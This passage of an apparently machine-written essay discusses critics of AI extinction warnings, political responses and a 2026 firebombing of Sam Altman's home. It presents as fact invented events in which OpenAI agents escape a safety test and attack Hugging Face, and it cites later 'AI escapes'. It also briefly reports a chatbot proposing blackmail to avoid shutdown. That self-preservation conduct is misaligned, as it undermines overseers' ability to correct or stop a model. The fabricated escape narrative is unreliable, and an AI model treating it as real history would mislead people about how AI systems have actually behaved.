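Regulating AI by its uses also leaves a gap. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a safety test, so they weren't working in medicine, commerce or any other sector with its own regulator. Existing criminal law may cover the break-in, but prosecutors act after the damage, which would be too late in the case of extinction. Lind's approach is therefore enough only if the danger of extinction is negligible, and calling fear of it a "panic" assumes that it is.

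The subtitle of the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". This distinction would protect moderates from dismissal if other critics respected it. Pinker had argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being intelligent is not the same as wanting to dominate, and that engineers test and improve AI as they do any other technology. Someone who believes this can reject predictions of doom and still want thorough testing.

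But Pinker treats some hedged estimates as doomsday forecasts too. He criticizes the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that in one version has an AI kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, so he thinks survival is at least twice as likely as extinction. Pinker points out that this estimate still makes extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. It is less clear whether he would also object to a researcher who puts the chance at 5%.

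Other critics compare the warnings to religion. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds "theological overtones" in the story that humanity is approaching a threshold with destruction or salvation beyond it. Amodei, one of Lennard's targets, makes a similar complaint about doomers. The comparison is partly apt, since nobody can check the prediction before crossing the threshold. But warnings about nuclear war have the same form, and a resemblance to religion does not show whether a superintelligence would pursue aims of its own.

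### The industry's own story

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the AI companies imposed the extinction story on everyone else. In his account, they have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and the danger is part of the myth because it implies that the inventions are extraordinarily powerful. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball wants people to ask why the industry gets to frame the question rather than argue over the number.

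Lennard is more concerned with who benefits. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She argues that, whatever the executives privately believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid addressing harms that AI already causes. Her argument is hard to answer because proof that the executives were sincere would not affect it.

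The idea that the warnings sell products is weaker. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell that week, and ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) links the fall to the prospect of less demand for chips and data centres. A few days of trading are weak evidence, and a warning could frighten shareholders while impressing customers. But asking the government to slow your company down is an unlikely way to sell its products. The idea fits MIRI worst, since MIRI has no AI to sell and wants to end the companies' main project. The experiments on extinction headlines found little sign of distraction among ordinary readers, though they did not test legislators.

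Critics have better reason to suspect hype when advocates choose words to attract a larger audience. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. When the video flopped, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it reached 10 million views. Spartz had found the murder deep in Anthropic's own paper, but a viewer who learns how he picked the title has some reason to distrust the next one.

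### A funded campaign for favourable rules

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, blames the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he means a well-funded network that includes former Biden officials. In September, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the reaction to the latest warnings was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming election and competition from open-source AI.

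Critics who allege regulatory capture say that companies want rules because the rules will hurt their competitors. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. The large company might welcome the law even if it made nobody safer. Legislators who want to prevent this can largely do so by exempting small developers.

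Sacks is right that a lot of money is behind the warnings. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Two of the most influential, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. More recently, the money has gone into reaching the public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, planned to spend $100,000 a month on videos and other online content. ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid another channel to make a single video that got 1.6 million views, while everything on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026.

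None of this shows that the donors want to protect Anthropic from competition, or that the warnings are false. The other side has rich backers too, and Sacks has started a super PAC. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he worries that many people in AI safety may be too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

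Kokotajlo's worry suggests that moderates who drop the call for an international halt and ask for tests may look less like fanatics but more like lobbyists. A testing rule that Anthropic can easily afford is much easier to present as a plan to help the company than a halt that would stop Anthropic along with everyone else. Soares thought politicians found SB 1047 "fishy" for a similar reason.

### Would hedging have prevented this?

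Few of the warnings that drew these accusations expressed certainty.

| Critic | Accusation | Warning | How certain the warning was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Bender, 2024 | Hype, fearmongering | Center for AI Safety's statement | Called extinction a risk |
| Lennard, September 2026 | Distraction, theology | The same statement, and executives' calls for a slowdown | Called extinction a risk |
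| Ball, October 2026 | The industry's own story | Coxon's post and Hubinger's estimate | "Could"; more than 10% |
| Pinker, November 2026 | Doom | Alexander's estimates | One in five to one in three |

The one-sentence statement of 2023 gave no probability and proposed no law, but Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, still attacked it in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Like Lambert and Newport, they object to the subject of extinction itself. They called even the term "existential risk" fearmongering, and wrote that "AI doomers" rely on junk science to promote a fantasy about all-powerful machines.

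Critics have dismissed moderate proposals too. An opponent of SB 1047 blamed that bill on "Doomer billionaires", and Lind uses the word "panic" against comprehensive AI regulation of any kind. Hanna and Bender also criticised a moderate measure, the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023, but for being "toothless". They want strict regulation of wrongful arrests, discrimination and wage theft. A campaigner could win them over by proposing tougher rules on those harms, but this would not placate Sacks.

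The attacks on the statement and on SB 1047 came before the book, so the book cannot have caused them, but earlier absolutist messaging may have contributed. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023, two months before the statement, that the most likely result of building superhuman AI was the death of everyone on Earth. Critics may have formed their idea of a doomer from him and then applied it to more cautious people. Researchers could test how much this matters by showing one group of voters an attack on a safety bill that quotes the book, showing another group the same attack with a 10% estimate of extinction risk quoted instead, and comparing support for the bill.

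Moderates who hedge can answer honestly when an opponent says that most AI researchers reject the prediction of certain doom. Someone who has put the risk at 5% can reply that this is close to what most researchers believe. An undecided senator may listen to that reply, even if a hostile columnist ignores it.

Most voters had not accepted the accusation of hype. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% of the electorate and 65% of swing voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". The question was about executives, whose warnings are usually hedged, so the result doesn't show whether voters would believe Yudkowsky and Soares.

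### Leicht's case against building a movement

Anton Leicht thinks AI safety advocates would make themselves easier to dismiss by building a popular movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written two weeks before the book came out, he took the book's title as a first sign of how crude a mass movement's message would be. He argues that most people who want AI regulation are not motivated by complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so a movement would have to attract them with fears about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies, and those concerns could then come to dominate it.

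This could happen to any movement, but he gives two reasons why AI safety is especially vulnerable. The first reason is that the right policies change as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or around a fixed limit on the computing used in training, would have an unworkable demand today. Experts can drop an outdated demand, but members of a movement tend to see that as betrayal. The second reason is that nobody can see the risk of extinction falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. He expects that members of an AI safety movement, without such a measure, would judge success by whatever else they care about.

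Leicht also fears that a movement would spoil the public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks they did so largely because they believed that opposition to the ban, whose best-known voices were Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organising that opposition, supporters of the ban could have called it a fake grassroots campaign. He says politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what many other voters think, and that paid organisers make the sign less reliable.

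Finally, he expects the public to judge respectable policy groups by the movement's worst moments. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when people can tell the two apart, but he doubts people could do so here, because the same donors would probably fund both. He would prefer small groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

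The angriest reply in the comments came from someone who makes videos about AI risk for the general public. The commenter asked how Leicht dared to suggest that a small group in San Francisco should decide who hears about a danger to everyone's children. They argued that politicians will do nothing without mass pressure, that mass pressure requires simple messages, and that people trust their neighbours more than experts. Leicht answered that he had no objection to people getting involved, only to strategists recruiting them. He added that if the public is as ready to act as the commenter believed, nobody needs to build the movement.

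People who are ready to act may still need someone to book a hall and tell them when the vote is, and opponents can call any organised campaign artificial. Leicht himself reports that Trump administration officials were already tracking AI safety funding and dismissing advice they could link to it. Advocates would have faced the accusation that Sacks now makes even if they had not built a movement, though paying for videos has given him more evidence for it.

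Another commenter disputed the claim that changing demands weaken a movement. Leicht had cited the Brexit campaign as a coalition that could not move on to a new cause. The commenter replied that much the same coalition had regrouped under the same leader by claiming that elites had thwarted Brexit, and that a movement for an AI pause might likewise keep expanding its goals and blame AI elites for every failure. The commenter thought this strengthened Leicht's conclusion, because this pattern rarely leads to good policy.

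A third warned against letting the issue become left against right. By autumn 2026 politicians and commentators were dividing that way, with Trump accusing Democrats of stoking the panic. Voters were less divided. In a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Kamala Harris voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The Future of Life Institute had also persuaded Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and labour unions to endorse a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI. That coalition crosses party lines, though Leicht would worry about what it might eventually demand.

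### Trump's hoax and Trump's guardrails

On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu reports that Trump put the danger in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

ABC News describes Trump's posts as a response to Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk rather than to MIRI. The three men had asked for more government oversight. Two days before the posts, Amodei had published an essay warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but most people would survive it. By answering a claim about the destruction of humanity, Trump could reject Amodei's request without discussing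 the threat to the internet.

Trump's tone softened over the next two months. On 19 September he promised an "AI Force" that would look for "BAD" using existing criminal and civil law. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that by 4 October this had become a task force under the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary as members. Trump told CBS in an interview broadcast on 8 November, "I don't mind guardrails", and seemed open to working on them with Democrats, as long as the rules did not leave the United States far behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that he left unclear how extensive these safeguards would be.

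Trump had changed his position less than these quotations suggest. By 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, he was already saying that guardrails could be added (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*). His November position looks more like a return to that view than a change of mind.

Other events explain the softer tone better than anything MIRI did. The Republicans had lost both the House and the Senate five days before the interview (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026), so Trump would soon need Democratic votes to pass any law. Polls showed that most voters were worried about AI. By 19 November, Jensen Huang, a Trump ally who called the risks overblown and had helped to shape White House AI policy, was also no longer chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. Trump's statements do not connect the change in tone to any extinction warnings.

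The book isn't needed to explain his hostility either. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in 2025, months before the book appeared, and Basu says he favoured rapid AI development from the start. The September warnings clearly provoked his posts, but the warnings were mostly hedged, and he had opposed regulation long before he heard them.

On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as then saying that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters to campaigners because a president who objects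 only to globalist regulation might still sign an American testing law, but would reject the treaty that MIRI wants.

Both versions continue with "or anything to control and stifle" AI, which could cover almost any rule. Yet days earlier, Trump's Commerce Department had announced new licence requirements for advanced AI chips in five countries, to keep Chinese companies from using the chips remotely. His administration was evidently willing to restrict AI when it saw China as the danger.

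## Violence attributed to extinction warnings

In the spring of 2026, critics of doomers began to accuse them of inspiring an attempted murder. Early on 10 April, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to prosecutors, he had written about humanity's "impending extinction" and wanted to kill Altman.

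### The attack and the court case

The bomb set fire to the top of a metal gate. Within an hour, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), Moreno-Gama allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters three miles away, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Neither incident injured anyone.

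Police say they found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document. The first part of the document, titled "Your Last Warning", called for killing AI company heads and their investors and listed names and addresses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). In it he allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. He faces eight state charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, and two federal charges over explosives and a firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May.

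His lawyers say he was in the middle of a mental health crisis, and one called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a bail hearing in May, they said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor answered that the defendant had spent weeks planning the attack. The judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in custody to protect the public, as Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports.

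In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to request a late checkout, because they thought he might have had help (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a hearing on 8 July, a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August. The suspect's lawyer said afterwards that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). As of July, no court had ruled on his motive.

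An incident two days after the firebombing is much weaker evidence about extinction warnings. Police arrested two people, aged 25 and 23, after reports of gunfire near Altman's home, and booked them for negligently firing a gun. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, counted this as a second attack on the house but noted that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted Altman. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident was unrelated to Altman.

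### What the accused had read and written

Six long posts appeared on a Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name between January and March 2026. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one of them, "A Eulogy for Man", which compares building superintelligence to inviting conquest by a more advanced civilisation. The post says that "a few insecure men at the top" have already made the choice for everyone, and asks whether people should lie back and let it happen. It then praises a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas.

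The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the account had also posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Dee writes in *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists* that Moreno-Gama recommended the book to his Instagram followers four months before the attack. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a partisan commentary from Garry's List, quotes a January post in which he called extinction from AI "nearly certain".

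He had evidently come across the absolutist message and largely accepted it. But he had joined the public Discord chat server of the campaign group PauseAI about two years before the attack, well over a year before the book came out. The book may have strengthened a fear he already had, or he may have recommended it because it matched his views. His posts from January to March also overlap with the period when, according to his lawyers, he was seeking treatment for psychosis.

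His known links to PauseAI are slight. The group says that he posted 34 messages on its Discord server, none of them an explicit call to violence, and had no other involvement. In December he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. Garry's List says that he "held six community roles" in PauseAI, but a Discord role is a label on a user's account, and many servers let members choose their own, so he could have had six without doing anything for the group.

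### From "everyone dies" to violence

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, blamed the book's title, writing, "This is the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'" (quoted in NonZero Newsletter). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, criticised the doomers' dark view of humanity and said that such ideas "do have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Fortune (2026) that when prominent doomers keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action.

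The worry is that a listener will treat the warning as a case for self-defence. Most people accept the use of force against an attacker who is about to kill a child. If a listener believes that a few identifiable executives are about to kill every child on Earth, force against them can seem even easier to justify. Certainty could make violence more likely by removing the doubt that might stop someone from killing over a prediction. It could also make prison less of a deterrent, since a person who expects to die soon anyway has less to lose.

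Hedging extinction warnings would only partly reduce the risk of violence. Someone who reasons by expected deaths would count a 10% chance of extinction as 800 million deaths, which could seem to justify almost anything. Altman himself signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. If high stakes alone made a warning dangerous, many of the industry's own warnings would be dangerous too.

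But high stakes are not enough to justify an attack, even for someone who cares only about the number of lives saved. The attack would also have to work:

expected lives saved = people at risk × reduction in the chance of extinction.

Soares, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, said that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." If killing an executive does not reduce the chance of extinction, it saves no lives in expectation, however many people are at risk. If it discredits the campaign for a treaty, it increases the expected number of deaths. Krishnan's misquotation leaves out "anyone", the most important word here, because OpenAI could replace a dead chief executive and its rivals would carry on.

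Mowshowitz adds that violence would be immoral even if it worked. He thinks campaigners often stress its ineffectiveness because that is less obvious than its immorality, and he complains that critics then accuse them of having no moral objection. The moral objection matters because an argument based only on effectiveness might not stop someone who is convinced that his own attack would succeed where others fail.

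Some of the people Mowshowitz quotes say that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone would use violence, so campaigners who condemn it must be cowards or insincere. He considers this a trap, because campaigners who supported violence would be monsters and those who reject it can be ignored. The taunt resembles Soares's own explanation of why politicians found SB 1047 "fishy", since in both cases people infer insincerity from an action that looks too small for the belief. Soares can answer that an international halt is a large enough demand and, unlike an assassination, would address the danger.

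Yudkowsky made the taunt easier in his 2023 article in *Time*, where he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Mowshowitz complains that critics have treated such calls for government enforcement as threats of violence. He relies on a familiar distinction, since wanting police to enforce the law doesn't imply approving of vigilantes. Even so, critics can easily quote the sentence about airstrikes without mentioning the treaty the strikes were meant to enforce.

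### Predictions and accusations

Mowshowitz does not think campaigners should hedge to prevent violence. He says people who believe the book's title should say it, because it describes cause and effect and does not assign moral blame. He thinks anyone who puts the probability of Y given X above about 90% can say "if X, then Y" without giving a number. He wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they think the words are accurate, and to stop saying the companies brought violence on themselves.

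Distinguishing predictions from accusations is more useful here than distinguishing "will" from "could", because an accusation of mass murder gives a reader someone to attack, while a prediction about superintelligence does not. "A Eulogy for Man" predicts extinction and blames a few men for it. Jacob Coxon hedged his prediction in September but still said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. If blame does more than certainty to provoke violence, his message was riskier in this respect than the book's title. Nobody has shown that it does, though, and someone who believes the title can easily work out who is trying to build superintelligence.

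Mowshowitz also criticises PauseAI's response to the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and said that everyone deserved to be safe, including Altman and his loved ones. Mowshowitz thinks the condemnation was sincere, but objects that the group also presented itself as the peaceful path that helps to avoid such attacks. He thinks this risked inflaming the situation for little benefit.

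PauseAI's warning that frightened people without a peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone is still plausible. It fits the research on fear appeals, where people respond better to a threat if they believe in a remedy. Moreno-Gama's essay treats the decision to build superintelligence as already made, so he may have had little faith in petitions. But he spent about two years on PauseAI's server, so access to a peaceful campaign was evidently not enough to give him that faith.

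### Blame and political damage

Altman responded within hours with a blog post that included a photo of his husband and child. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and have "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally." He first suspected that a critical profile in The New Yorker had played a part. He had called the profile "incendiary" but later withdrew the word. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, also asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*.

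Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty, and both have argued publicly against violence. A person who reads them and decides to kill someone has rejected their advice, so I think they bear little if any moral responsibility for the attack. But a speaker can be blameless and still have made an attack slightly more likely. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, made much the same distinction. He thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and that preventing this needs "active, ongoing effort".

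Neither question bears on whether the warning is true. If superintelligence would kill everyone, somebody's misuse of the warning would not change that. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who said that people who promote the idea of AI ending humanity "are contributing to this" and that it "has to stop". Taken literally, that would forbid a true warning as well as a false one, and silence would do the most harm if the warning were true.

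Talking only about nearer-term harms would not remove the risk of violence. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The Inquirer reports that Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres. Mowshowitz found members of the public cheering the attack on Altman in Instagram comments, for reasons he thought had nothing to do with extinction.

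Blame for the violence could do campaigners serious political damage, whether or not it is fair. A senator who wants to avoid meeting MIRI can now cite a firebombing, and an opponent can describe a testing bill as a reward for extremists. Rapid condemnation probably limits the damage. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened. But a voter who hears that the suspect posted on PauseAI's forum has less help telling peaceful groups from violent ones than participants in the radical flank experiments had.

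Polls from before and after April show no lasting collapse in public concern. The share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly was almost the same in September as in February, and support for independent safety standards was still overwhelming in September. Members of both parties in Congress also continued to work on AI safety bills over the summer. But these figures cannot isolate the effect of the attack. The AI escapes of July and August could have restored any support that campaigners lost in April, or support could have fallen briefly between polls. The polls also do not show how people felt about PauseAI or more moderate groups.

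### What one case can show

In this case, a person who believed extinction was nearly certain was charged with attempted murder, but a single case can't establish how often that belief leads to violence. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely. That share amounts to more than 40 million people, almost none of whom have attacked anyone.

Such a low rate doesn't prove that the message is harmless either, because even a tiny increase in risk matters across an audience of that size. If this was the only attack of its kind in a year, the underlying rate could, by the usual statistical standard, be anything from one attack every 40 years to five or six a year. Researchers would still have to estimate how many of those attacks would have happened without the message. A young man with psychosis who had never heard of superintelligence might have become fixated on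 something else, or might never have hurt anyone.

Campaigners can take simple precautions without that estimate. They can avoid calling people murderers, say plainly and often that violence is wrong, and monitor their own forums. A moderator warned Moreno-Gama in December, four months before the attack, but a warning about the forum's rules could at most stop him from posting there. Somebody who writes that it is time to act may need a conversation or medical help.
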